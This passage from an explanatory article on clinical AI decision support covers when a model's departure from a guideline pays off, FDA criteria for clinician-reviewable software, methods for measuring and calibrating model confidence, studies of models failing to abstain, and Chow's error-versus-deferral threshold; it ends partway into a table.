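Recht argues that this way of scoring predictions almost guarantees that the formula will do better than the expert. If 80 of 100 patients with identical recorded data recover, a formula that predicts recovery for all of them is right 80 times. An expert who names 20 exceptions from the same data has no basis for choosing them, so on average 16 of those 20 will recover. The expert is then right about 68 times (64 correct predictions of recovery and 4 correct exceptions). To be right more than 80 times, the expert needs information that the formula lacks.

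This suggests that an override based on a new fact might improve on the rule, while one that only reweighs the rule's own inputs probably won't, unless the rule was badly made. Recht also warns that algorithmic systems can erode expertise and crowd out discretionary judgement. Clinicians who stop looking for facts the rule doesn't account for may become worse at finding them.

### Patients the guideline was not written for

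Defenders of overrides reply that guidelines describe typical patients. Trials often exclude people who are very old or have several diseases, and a guideline usually deals with one disease at a time. A blood pressure target that protects a healthy 60-year-old from a stroke can make a frail 85-year-old faint and break a hip. A patient with heart failure, diabetes and kidney disease may be prescribed a long list of drugs from three guidelines, each sensible on its own. Xie and Du found that such guidelines can also contradict each other.

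Meehl's book quotes a more radical version of this reply from the psychologist Gordon Allport. Allport argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular one doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of reoffending, because the causes in that person's own life determine the outcome. In 1952 the epidemiologist Bradford Hill gave what seems the right answer, that if every patient were unique in this sense, clinicians could learn nothing from past patients either. A doctor who relaxes the blood pressure target for a frail patient is relying on experience of other frail patients, so the sensible objection is that the guideline has put this patient in the wrong group.

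When a guideline overlooks a reason not to use a drug, the remedy is often a better rule. If fainting makes a drug unsuitable, the rule writers can add fainting as a condition, which benefits every such patient, including those whose notes the model would have misread. If a model keeps flagging the same exception, the rule may be missing a condition. Overrides are more useful for combinations too rare to include in a guideline, and for the months or years before a guideline is updated.

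### How many overrides have to be right

A model can find most of a rule's mistakes and still make care worse. In this invented example, a rule gives the right recommendation in 950 of 1,000 cases. The model flags 100 patients as exceptions, but the rule is wrong for only 40 of them. Overriding the rule for all 100 would correct 40 errors and introduce 60, raising the total from 50 to 70.

| | Rule is right | Rule is wrong | Total |
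|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags an exception | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Model agrees with the rule | 890 | 10 | 900 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

If the system follows the model every time, it corrects 40 of the rule's errors but introduces 60 new ones, so 930 cases end up right instead of 950. The model caught 80% of the rule's errors and wrongly flagged only about 6% of the patients for whom the rule was right, which would look respectable in a published evaluation. The total still falls because the rule is right 19 times as often as it is wrong, so 6% of its successes is more cases than 80% of its failures. The example also favours the model by assuming that its alternative is right whenever the exception is real.

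Counting cases treats every mistake as equally serious. To allow for differences, let *q* be the share of flagged exceptions that are real, *B* the average benefit of a correct override and *H* the average harm of a wrong one:

- expected gain per override = *qB* − (1 − *q*)*H*
- overrides pay only if *qB* > (1 − *q*)*H*, which is the same as *q* > *H*/(*B* + *H*)

In the example *q* is 0.4, so overriding would pay only if a correct override did more than 1.5 times as much good as a wrong one did harm. The more harmful a wrong override is, the more often the model has to be right:

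| Harm of a wrong override, compared with the benefit of a correct one | Share of flagged exceptions that must be real |
|---|---|
| A quarter as large | More than 20% |
| Equal | More than 50% |
| Four times as large | More than 80% |
| Nineteen times as large | More than 95% |

The same model could be well worth following where the rule performs badly. Suppose the rule is right for only 700 of 1,000 elderly patients with several diseases, and the model again catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags about 6% of the correct decisions. Following the model would then correct 240 decisions and make about 44 correct ones wrong, raising the number of correct decisions from 700 to about 896. The reply about untypical patients is strong in this case. But complicated patients may be harder for the model too, so a hospital would have to measure *q* in this group instead of assuming that the model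 performs as well as it does on other patients.

Having a clinician review the flags also changes the result. If a doctor examines all 100 flags for the first 1,000 patients and accepts 30 of the 40 real exceptions and 15 of the 60 false ones, the number of correct decisions rises to 965. This is 15 more than the rule alone achieves, but it requires 100 reviews. If the doctor accepted every flag, the total would fall back to 930.

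Hospitals seldom know *q*, and the model's stated confidence can't replace it until someone has compared that confidence with patient outcomes. This comparison is difficult because once a clinician follows an override, nobody can observe what would have happened under the treatment the guideline recommended.

One partial solution is what Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls "shadow deployment", in which the software runs on live cases without affecting care. A hospital could log each exception the model would make while clinicians follow the rule, then count how many of the flagged patients did badly. This gives a rough estimate of *q* without exposing anyone to a wrong override, though it can't show that the model's alternative would have worked better.

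### Four tests for an override

Even without good figures, a hospital can ask questions that bear on the terms in the formula.

1. **Has someone verified the inputs?** An apparent exception is often a mistake in the data. If the model misread the 82-year-old's weight as 68 kg, it might argue that a dose of 2.5 mg was too low. Checking the weight removes the false exception and so raises *q*.
2. **Can clinicians reverse the error?** A mistake that shows early and does no lasting damage has a small *H*.
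3. **Can a clinician check the reason in time?** A doctor with ten minutes and access to the source can reject many of the false exceptions. A reason that disappears when the model runs again on the same note deserves little weight.
4. **Will outcomes show who was right?** Without them nobody can estimate *q*, *B* or *H*, and the hospital will know no more after 1,000 overrides than it did after ten.

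The first test should be compulsory, because a departure based on a false fact isn't a real exception. The second and third can partly make up for each other. A minor, reversible departure needs less checking, while an irreversible one needs a clinician with enough time to review it. The fourth matters mainly for the future, because it determines whether the hospital can ever justify giving the model more freedom.

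The examples below apply the tests to four decisions. The last assumes an invented hospital protocol for restarting apixaban seven days after a treated bleed, because without one the model would have no rule to override.

| Rule | Inputs | Harm if the override is wrong | Time to check | Outcomes | Who may depart from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on a vancomycin dose | Weight, kidney function, drug levels | Kidney damage, sometimes permanent | Usually, before the next dose | Drug level within days | Clinician or pharmacist only |
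| No penicillin for a patient with a recorded allergy | Often old or vague | Possibly a fatal reaction | Yes, if the patient can talk | Quick | Clinician, after correcting the record |
| Interval between screening mammograms | Family history, often incomplete | False alarm if too early, missed cancer if too late | Weeks | Years | Model may suggest an earlier test; clinician decides |
| Restart apixaban on day 7 | Endoscopy report, stroke risk | Stroke or another bleed | Days | Weeks, but few events | Clinician, who sees both dates |

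The model should never be able to exceed the dose limit on its own. A few lines of code to check the model's answer could have stopped the excessive doses that the vancomycin system TDM-AID recommended. Some patients may need more than the limit allows, so a pharmacist should be able to authorise a higher dose. A blood test soon shows whether that dose was right, so the hospital can learn which patients need more and revise the limit.

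The allergy alert offers a better case for using the model's judgement. Suppose the record lists a penicillin allergy, but an old note explains that the reaction was an upset stomach in childhood, and another shows that the patient took amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, last year without trouble. This is close to a "broken leg" case, in which a fact the rule doesn't consider justifies departing from it. The model still shouldn't override the alert, because the possible harm is too great. It can show the two notes to the doctor, who asks the patient and corrects the allergy entry if it is wrong. The rule then gives the right answer at this visit and the next without an override. If the patient is unconscious and can't be asked, the alert stands and the doctor chooses another antibiotic if there is one.

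When a model departs from a screening guideline, it matters whether it suggests screening earlier or later. An earlier mammogram risks a false alarm and some unnecessary tests, but a delay risks missing a cancer while it is still curable. A hospital might therefore let the model suggest earlier screening on fairly modest evidence, such as a relative's diagnosis mentioned in a letter, and require much more evidence before it suggests a delay. The hospital won't know for years whether either policy helped.

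Restarting apixaban earlier than day 7 risks a second bleed, and restarting it later risks a stroke. Either can be fatal, so the decision to depart from the protocol has to depend more on the reason for departing. If the model suggests waiting until day 14 because the endoscopist could not fully treat the bleeding vessel, that reason is a fact that the seven-day protocol doesn't cover and that the doctor can check in the endoscopy report. If the model suggests day 3 because atrial fibrillation causes strokes, that reason adds nothing new, since the protocol already takes that risk into account.

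### What US regulators expect a clinician to be able to review

The third test resembles a condition in US law. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains that condition in its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 29 January 2026 to replace a version dated 6 January. Software for health professionals falls outside the legal definition of a medical device, and therefore outside FDA's oversight of devices, if it meets four criteria. Under the fourth, its purpose must include letting the professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

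To meet this criterion, FDA recommends that developers:

- state who should use the software, and for which patients
- identify the inputs the software needs
- describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm
- show the relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or unexpected values

The guidance adds that clinicians benefit from seeing how the logic applied to their patient, for instance with the patient's data matched to a guideline's criteria.

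A rule executor can produce that match directly. A model's override is harder to review because the model's stated reasons may not be what produced it. The clinician can still check whether the quoted fact is true and whether it justifies an exception. That check is probably enough when the model cites an untreated vessel in an endoscopy report, but it isn't enough when the model cites a general impression of frailty.

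Two of FDA's examples show when the agency treats decision support software as a medical device. One program uses family history, earlier mammograms and the patient's status for BRCA1 (a gene linked to breast cancer) to recommend that a clinician consider more frequent mammograms. It can fall outside the device definition if the clinician can review the basis for the recommendation. Another program lists follow-up options after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. FDA treats it as a device despite the large training set, because the developer doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, the make-up of the training data or the variables that most influenced the advice.

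The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The agency also cites automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence shows the advice is wrong, and expects this bias to be worse when the decision is urgent.

According to the National Law Review, the 6 January text removed most of the language under which time-critical software automatically failed the third criterion, and added time pressure to the discussion of the fourth. Two digoxin examples illustrate the result. Software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes the drug, much like one of the old Columbia-Presbyterian rules, can stay outside the definition of a device, but software that assesses the likelihood of digoxin poisoning and indicates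 an antidote for high-risk patients falls within it.

The third criterion also affects how a model should present an override. Software that issues a specific directive doesn't meet it, although FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This exemption would probably be hard to apply to a directive to disregard an applicable guideline, since the guideline's recommendation is normally a second reasonable option. Showing both the guideline's recommendation and the model's, with the reason for the departure, fits the guidance better.

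The guidance is non-binding, and it doesn't settle when a departure is good medicine or who is responsible if it harms the patient. Software that fails the criteria is still allowed but is subject to regulation as a device. In August 2026, FDA opened a wider debate with *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that the agency describes as neither draft nor final guidance. According to Arnold & Porter, the paper discusses rating risk by how independently the software acts and how severe the harm from a wrong output would be. These two scales are similar to the tests about checking and reversibility.

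The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Groups representing healthcare providers asked FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

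The providers' argument is strongest when applied to the model's overall record. A doctor treating the 82-year-old can check the endoscopy report to see whether the vessel was left untreated, and it is fair to hold the doctor responsible for checking. But the doctor can't know how often the model is right when it recommends delaying an anticoagulant. The developer or the hospital has to measure that and tell the doctor before asking for approval.

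## Measuring how confident the model should be

The doctor treating the 82-year-old needs to know how far to trust one answer about one patient, and the average accuracy a developer can report doesn't help much with that, even when it's high. According to Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026), a leaderboard for medical exam questions, the best models answer more than 96% correctly, and the company has stopped testing new models on it. A confidence signal is useful only if it helps someone find the few answers that are still wrong.

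### Five ways to get a confidence signal

Suppose a hospital asks a model whether the 82-year-old's bleeding most likely comes from an ulcer, a diverticulum (a small pouch in the wall of the bowel) or a tumour. An endoscopy can later show which is right, so the hospital can check this answer, unlike one about the restart date.

The simplest signal is a confidence score that the model outputs with its answer. A developer prompts for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, and the model outputs "ulcer, 90". This adds a few words and works with any model. However, the model generates the number in the same way as the rest of its text. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, warn that the number may partly reflect how the model follows instructions rather than how uncertain it is.

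Token probabilities come from an earlier step. Before a model writes a token, which is a fragment of text, it gives every possible token a score. If the options are labelled A, B and C, software can take the scores ℓ for those three letters and convert them into probabilities:

- *p*ₖ = exp(ℓₖ) / (exp(ℓ_A) + exp(ℓ_B) + exp(ℓ_C))

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 would give 67% for the ulcer, 24% for the diverticulum and 9% for the tumour. The method needs no extra calls to the model, but the company that runs the model has to provide the scores. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI does not provide them for its reasoning models. The method suits a choice between labelled options better than a written plan, because a model can word the same plan in many ways.

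Measuring agreement across repeated samples requires only the model's answers. The software asks the model the same question many times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and counts how often each answer appears. If 14 of 20 answers are "ulcer", the signal is 70%. For open questions, the software must first group answers that mean the same thing. Byun and colleagues used 20 samples, so each case cost about 20 times as much as a single answer. Agreement also can't reveal a mistake that all the samples share. Sharma, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models*, point out that a model can be perfectly consistent and wrong if every answer lacks the same piece of evidence.

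A second model can check the first model's answer. It receives the record, the question and the answer, then estimates whether the answer is right. This takes at least one more model call. It helps most when the two models make different mistakes, which is far from certain if they were trained on similar text. Researchers also use models to mark test answers, but those models usually have the answer key, which a checker in a hospital would not have.

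Finally, a hospital can train a confidence estimator on past cases with known answers. The simplest version, Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve that converts the model's confidence score into the accuracy observed at that score. More complex versions use the model's internal state. *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) added a component to a medical image model with about 2.5 billion parameters and trained it to give a probability for every option. Its calibration error was up to ten times lower than that of a version trained to write its answer as text, and accuracy was similar on most tasks. The new version also learned from more labels per image, so the added component may not account for all of the improvement.

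| Signal | Main cost | Access to the model's internals |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | A few extra words | None |
| Token probabilities | Almost none | Scores for the answer tokens |
| Agreement across samples | Many calls per case, such as 20 | None |
| Second model as checker | At least one more call | None |
| Trained estimator | Past cases with known answers, and retraining when the model changes | None for Platt scaling of a stated number; full access for versions that read the internal state |

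### Calibration and discrimination

A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. A model that gives 100 answers, each with 90% confidence, and gets 75 right is overconfident.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What 90% confidence implies | 90 | 10 |
| What happened | 75 | 25 |

The model is overconfident by 15 percentage points. Expected calibration error (ECE) extends this comparison to a model that states many different numbers. Software sorts the answers into bands by confidence, often ten of equal width, and compares average confidence with accuracy in each. It then averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

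- ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ/*n*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of answers in band *m* and *n* is the total. All 100 answers fall into one band, so the ECE is |0.75 − 0.90| = 0.15.

The Brier score compares each answer's confidence *c* with its result *z*, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

- Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*c*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ)²

Each right answer contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one 0.9² = 0.81. The score is therefore (75 × 0.01 + 25 × 0.81)/100 = 0.21. Lower is better for both measures.

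Neither directly shows discrimination, the signal's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The three invented models below each get 75 of 100 answers right.

| Confidence the model states | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
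|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every answer | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 75% for every answer | 0 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 90% for 80 answers (72 right), 15% for the other 20 (3 right) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.82 |

The second model is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a doctor decide which answers to check. With the third model, a hospital could use the 80 confident answers and defer the other 20 to a clinician. Coverage, the share of cases the system answers without deferral, would be 80%. Selective risk, the error rate among those cases, would be 10% instead of 25%.

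Calibration is much easier to fix than discrimination. Byun and colleagues tested eight open models on questions about medical images and found all of them overconfident. Qwen3-VL-32B, for instance, was right 65% of the time with an average confidence of 95%. For stated confidence on closed questions, Platt scaling cut the ECE of the mid-sized models from 0.243 to 0.038. It did not change AUROC, because it rescales the confidence scores without changing their order.

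An estimator needs new information to improve the order. Byun and colleagues added a signal based on how much the model's output changes when software distorts the image, since a model that barely reacts is probably not relying on the scan. The added signal raised AUROC by an average of 5.3 points. A hospital could try something similar with text, such as removing the endoscopy report from the record and checking whether the recommendation changes.

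Machcha and colleagues used labelled cases for a different method, conformal prediction, which returns a set of answers instead of a number. For each labelled question, the software takes 1 minus the probability the model gave the correct option. It then finds the value *q* that about 90% of these results don't exceed. For a new question, it keeps every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − *q*. If *q* were 0.8, the cutoff would be 20%, so the set for the bleeding patient would contain the ulcer (67%) and the diverticulum (24%) but not the tumour (9%).

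A larger set means the model is less certain. The set will contain the correct option at least 90% of the time, but only on average, and only if new patients resemble those in the labelled cases. The guarantee also assumes that one of the options the model chooses from is correct.

### How well the signals find errors

Stated confidence has been a poor guide to whether a model's answer is right. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models of the GPT-4o generation on 1,965 multiple-choice questions from five specialties. Average confidence was 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones. GPT-4o was underconfident, with 74% accuracy and 63% average confidence, but its confidence averaged only about 5 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

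Newer models showed the same weakness on brain scans. In *Answer or Defer?* (November 2026), Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues showed eight open models 3,888 single images (slices) from MRI scans of healthy volunteers and of patients treated for glioma, a brain tumour. The models had to decide whether each slice showed a tumour or gross abnormality and state their confidence. The researchers then tried every possible confidence threshold on the glioma patients' slices.

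No threshold brought any model's error rate down to 5%. With a 10% limit, Gemma-4-12B could keep 24.4% of the slices, and no other model could keep more than 2.5%. The researchers chose these thresholds after seeing the results, so performance on new patients would probably be worse. Some "errors" may be defensible, because the reference came from outlines drawn using several types of scan, and the models were given only one. But the four models the researchers rechecked using only large lesions and clearly distant healthy tissue still couldn't meet the 5% limit.

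Gemma-4-12B's average confidence suggests why the signal failed. It was about 97% when the model reported a tumour and 90.5% when it didn't, whether or not the answer was right, so it mostly reflected which answer the model had given. How often each answer is right depends on how common the disease is among the patients. Among the glioma slices, 17% of Gemma's "yes" answers were wrong. The researchers calculate that if only one slice in ten showed disease, 81% of the same model's "yes" answers would be wrong.

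*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) reports that calibration and discrimination also vary by clinical specialty and type of question. A hospital therefore can't assume that a signal tested in one clinic will work in another. Maximin Lange, who has tested models on medical cases, described an extreme example to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), in which a recommendation for a patient unlike any in the model's training carried the same confidence score as one for a textbook case.

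The choice of confidence signal can make a large difference. Sharma and colleagues developed one for cases with a fixed list of possible diagnoses. For each diagnosis, the model writes descriptions of invented patients. Software measures how closely each description resembles the real patient's, and the diagnoses with the closest matches gain probability over several rounds. The table shows results for AlpaCare-7B, a small medical model, on symptom descriptions with six possible diagnoses. The last two columns are derived from the published error rates.

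| Signal | Error rate, all cases | Error rate at 80% coverage | Errors among the 20 of 100 cases deferred | Errors expected if deferred at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented patients | 0.21 | 0.13 | 11 | 4 |
| Agreement across samples | 0.49 | 0.40 | 17 | 10 |
| Token probabilities | 0.63 | 0.59 | 16 | 13 |

The error rates of 0.13, 0.40 and 0.59 make the new signal look far better than it is, because most of the gap existed before any deferral. The method also changes the diagnoses themselves, and the older signals failed most severely on AlpaCare-7B. The last two columns are a fairer comparison, and the new signal still does better there, finding more than twice as many errors as chance would.

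The new signal had an average AUROC of 0.92 on published case reports across six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, compared with 0.76 for token probabilities, 0.70 for stated confidence and 0.58 for agreement. The low temperature of 0.2 may have lowered agreement's score, because at that setting a model rarely varies its answers, even when they are wrong.

The new method takes 15 to 25 seconds per patient, although a faster trained version exists. A hospital with labelled cases may not need either version. For one of the models, a simpler classifier that only compared descriptions scored 0.95 after it was adjusted on labelled cases, compared with 0.92 for the invented patients.

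### When none of the options is right

Another way to test confidence is to remove the correct answer and see whether the model abstains, as it should. Abstaining means that the model itself declines to answer.

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, August 2026) tested five models on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The researchers first added warnings that clinical details might be missing, and the models' confidence hardly changed. They count this as a failure, but the warnings were false because no facts had been removed, and accuracy hardly changed either, so keeping the same confidence was arguably correct.

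The second experiment is stronger evidence. The researchers replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The five models chose this option on 15.6% to 38.2% of the questions. The table includes three of these models.

| Model | Accuracy on the original questions | Abstained once the correct option was gone | Average stated confidence then | Wrong with confidence above 80% |
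|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 38.2% | 86.3% | 42.8% |
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 19.2% | 69.1% | 18.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 23.8% | 99.8% | 76.0% |

GPT-5 abstained half as often as GPT-4o, but its average confidence fell from 81% to 69%, and it made far fewer confident errors. A hospital that looked only at abstention would have preferred GPT-4o, but it might have preferred GPT-5 if it had also used the stated confidence. The wording of the new option may also have made the models less likely to choose it, because a model that had identified the missing answer had enough information and could reasonably have treated the option as false.

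Other studies found similar behaviour with different wording. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the correct choice from 990 questions in two sets, and five leading models still picked an answer 53% to 82% of the time. The models also answered inappropriately, on average, 78% of 191 open questions that physicians wrote to provoke mistakes. Prompts that stressed safety made these responses less common but did not eliminate them.

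In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues gave models an explicit "I abstain" option and described the choice as safety-critical, with clinical consequences. The models rarely chose it, even when the researchers hid the question. Gaps in medical knowledge can't explain that result, since nobody could answer a hidden question. The models seem to habitually choose something from any list, which is usually the best strategy in an exam.

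Instructions can weaken this tendency. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (October 2026), models were told that there might be no valid option, and wrong choices carried a penalty. They still chose an invalid option in 9.9% to 52.2% of cases. On questions the models had reliably answered before, the rate was 9.1% for Gemini 3 Flash and 12.8% for GPT-5 mini. Both are small versions of models that are no longer the newest, so the leading models of late 2026 may do better.

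The percentages depend partly on the test's design. *CLEAR* (2026), which covers 17 models, shows that abstention depends on the number of wrong options and on whether the option to abstain reads "None of the above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance". Most of those models abstained more when they reasoned in writing first. But Machcha and colleagues found almost no benefit from written reasoning, and a "thinking" mode made the Qwen models slightly less likely to abstain, so it would be unwise to rely on longer reasoning to make a model cautious.

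### When the record lacks a fact

In hospitals, missing facts are much more common than answer lists with no correct option. Machcha and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to delete the details that exam questions depended on, then added an option to abstain. They tested models up to GPT-4.1. Adding the option made the models more uncertain and more likely to abstain, while deleting the details had a much smaller effect.

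Human reviewers examined 49 of the altered questions and judged that the model should have abstained on 38. It abstained on only 5 of them, so a doctor could infer very little from a confident answer. The model seldom abstained without good reason, though, so a doctor could take an abstention seriously.

A study of drug reimbursement in South Korea tested newer models on a task closer to following a guideline. Seo, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models*, took 74 drug regimens for cervical, uterine and ovarian cancer and wrote three cases for each. Every condition for reimbursement was either met, not met or unevaluable because the case lacked the fact. The correct decision followed from a fixed rule:

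- eligible if every condition is met
- ineligible if at least one condition is not met
- undeterminable if no condition is known to fail but at least one is unevaluable

For example, national insurance covers the drug topotecan as a second treatment for recurrent cervical cancer. If the case description includes the recurrence but not whether topotecan would be the first or second treatment, the decision is undeterminable. The six models received the official guideline and the definitions of all three outcomes.

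| Type of case | Share classified correctly, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Eligible | 93.2% to 98.6% |
| Ineligible | 86.5% to 97.3% |
| Undeterminable | 44.6% (GPT-5.4) to 70.3% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

Of the 235 errors, 196 came from deciding a case that lacked a necessary fact, and the models nearly always decided in the patient's favour. Only 19 errors came from unnecessary doubt. Asking the models to verify each condition step by step made no significant difference. Repeating the question would probably have exposed few of these errors, since each model's accuracy varied by at most about 2 points between runs.

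Seo and colleagues call this pattern information gap-filling, but some of the models may not have detected that information was missing, because they often overlooked conditions in subheadings and footnotes, such as a requirement that only designated hospitals prescribe certain drugs. The cases were also synthetic, and the rule is stricter than clinical practice, where the lack of a record of earlier treatment may reasonably suggest that there was none.

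Once someone has coded the conditions, a rule executor can handle the final step by applying the three-way rule without error, much as the pancreatic cancer rule returns "Cannot decide" with a list of the missing inputs. The model then only has to report whether each fact is in the record, and it doesn't need a confidence signal to detect an empty required field.

### Three reasons for doubt

If a model recommends restarting the 82-year-old's apixaban on day 7 with 60% confidence, the number could reflect three quite different problems.

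| Reason for doubt | Example | How to detect it | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks knowledge | It has not learned of a new guideline on restarting after a bleed | The answer changes when the model receives the guideline, or other models disagree | Supply the source, or defer to a clinician who knows the subject |
| The record lacks a fact | The endoscopy report is missing | Compare the record with the list of facts the decision needs | Find the report or ask the endoscopist |
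| Medicine lacks an answer | No guideline sets a date and the studies do not settle it | Check the guidelines, and ask whether specialists disagree | Show the options and ask what the patient fears more |

Choosing the wrong action wastes time or does harm. For example, a better model can't supply a missing endoscopy report, and another blood test can't make up for a trial that nobody has run. Deferring to a clinician is safe in all three situations, but a doctor who receives only a confidence score of 60% has to work out the problem from the beginning.

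Sharma and colleagues make part of this distinction by separating cases in which the symptoms fit several diagnoses, which call for more tests, from unfamiliar cases in which the model's estimate is unreliable, which call for deferral. Some versions of their method measure the two separately by estimating a range of plausible probabilities instead of a single one. That helps with diagnosis, but ordering more tests is the right response only if a test could settle the question, and there may be no such test for the restart date.

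A model's explanation of why it is unsure is not dependable. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) includes an example from a model trained to abstain. Asked what a vaccine vial monitor indicates, the model chose "I don't know" and cited a lack of context, although the exam had an official answer. The question may have been vague, or the model may not have known the answer and given the wrong reason for abstaining, and a reader can't tell which from the explanation.

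The third kind of doubt also makes calibration hard to measure, because there is no correct answer to compare with the model's. If no reference gives the right day, nobody can check whether day 7 was "right" in 60% of such cases. The model could instead estimate something a hospital can count, such as the chance of another bleed within 30 days of restarting on day 7. If such patients bled again about as often as the model predicted, its estimates would be calibrated. The doctor and patient would still have to decide how much risk of bleeding to accept for a lower risk of stroke.

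## Setting the threshold and routing the case

Suppose a model gives a 90% chance that the 82-year-old is bleeding from an ulcer, and past cases show that such predictions are right about 90% of the time. Someone still has to decide whether 90% is high enough to use the answer without a clinician's review. That depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do and how much a review costs, so a threshold that suits one question may be far too low for another.

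### The cost of an error and the cost of a deferral

C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule for pattern-recognition machines in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Let *p* be the chance that the model's answer is right, *E* the loss from a wrong answer, and *D* the loss from deferring to a clinician. We assume for now that a right answer carries no loss and that the clinician is always right.

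- expected cost of using the answer = (1 − *p*)*E*
- cost of deferral = *D*
- using the answer is cheaper if (1 − *p*)*E* < *D*, which is the same as *p* > 1 − *D*/*E*

If an error is 20 times as bad as a deferral, the threshold is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. If it is 50 times as bad, the threshold is 0.98. Errors and deferrals can be compared in money, time or harm to patients, because the threshold depends only on their ratio.

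For any threshold *τ*, a hospital can calculate coverage and selective risk from past cases:

- coverage = (cases with confidence of at least *τ*) / (all cases)
- selective risk = (wrong answers among those cases) / (cases with confidence of at least *τ*)

The total cost is *D* for each deferred case plus *E* for each wrong answer the system gives. The table applies this to 1,000 invented cases, with *D* = 1.

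| Threshold | Answered | Errors | Coverage | Selective risk | Cost if *E* = 20 | Cost if *E* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 800 | 64 | 80% | 8% | 1,480 | 3,400 |
| 0.9 | 600 | 24 | 60% | 4% | 880 | 1,600 |
| Defer every case | 0 | 0 | 0% | None | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With *E* = 20, the threshold of 0.9 gives the lowest total loss of the three options, with 400 from its 400 deferrals and 480 from its 24 errors. At 0.8, the total loss is higher than if clinicians decided everything, even though 92% of the system's answers are right.

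Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 adds 200 answers, and 40 of them are wrong. Each extra answer avoids a deferral, which has a penalty of 1, but adds an expected error penalty of 0.2 × 20 = 4. The average error rate for all the answers a hospital uses doesn't show this, so the hospital should also check the error rate just above the threshold.

With *E* = 50, deferring every case gives the lowest loss. Chow's threshold is then 0.98, so a few extremely confident answers might still be worth using if the hospital had enough past cases to check them.

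Deferral carries a higher penalty where specialists are scarce. If *D* is 4 and *E* is 20, Chow's threshold falls to 0.8. In the example, thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9 both give a total penalty of 2,080, compared with 4,000 for deferring everything. They tie because the 200 extra answers given at the 0.8 threshold are right exactly 80% of the time.

### Fallible clinicians and overconfident models

Clinicians also make mistakes. If they are wrong in a share *h* of the deferred cases, a deferral costs *D* + *hE*, and the rule becomes:

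- use the answer if *p* > 1 − *h* − *D*/*E*

With *D* = 1, *E* = 20 and *h* = 5%, the threshold drops from 0.95 to 0.90.

Counting clinicians' errors can reverse the earlier result. If clinicians would get 50 of the 1,000 cases wrong, spread evenly, and *E* is 50, deferring every case costs 1,000 + 50 × 50 = 3,500. With the threshold at 0.9, clinicians make 20 errors on the 400 deferred cases and the model makes 24 on the other 600, so the total cost is 400 + 44 × 50 = 2,600.

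But the deferred cases are probably harder for clinicians too. If 40 of their 50 errors fell among those 400 cases, the threshold of 0.9 would cost 3,600, slightly more than deferring everything. The clinicians' overall error rate is the same in both versions, but on the 600 cases the model answers, they would have made 30 errors in the first version and 10 in the second. A hospital needs to measure how many errors clinicians make on those cases before it lets the model answer them.

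Chow's rule also assumes that confidence is calibrated. If a model's confidence is 95% but only 85% of its answers at that level are right, software following the rule will still give those answers, each with an expected loss of 0.15 × 20 = 3, three times the loss from deferring. The remedy is to recalibrate the confidence on local cases, or to treat it as a score rather than a probability and choose the cutoff from the error rates observed on those cases.

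Allahyar, White and colleagues (2026) published unusually detailed figures for this kind of choice in *GLiDE*. GLiDE V1.2 is a "decision model", which assigns a probability to each option on a list without writing any text. The test used general questions, not clinical ones. The last column below uses the invented costs *D* = 1 and *E* = 20, and assumes that whoever answers the deferred questions is always right.

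| Confidence at least | Answers kept | Accuracy of those answers | Cost per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
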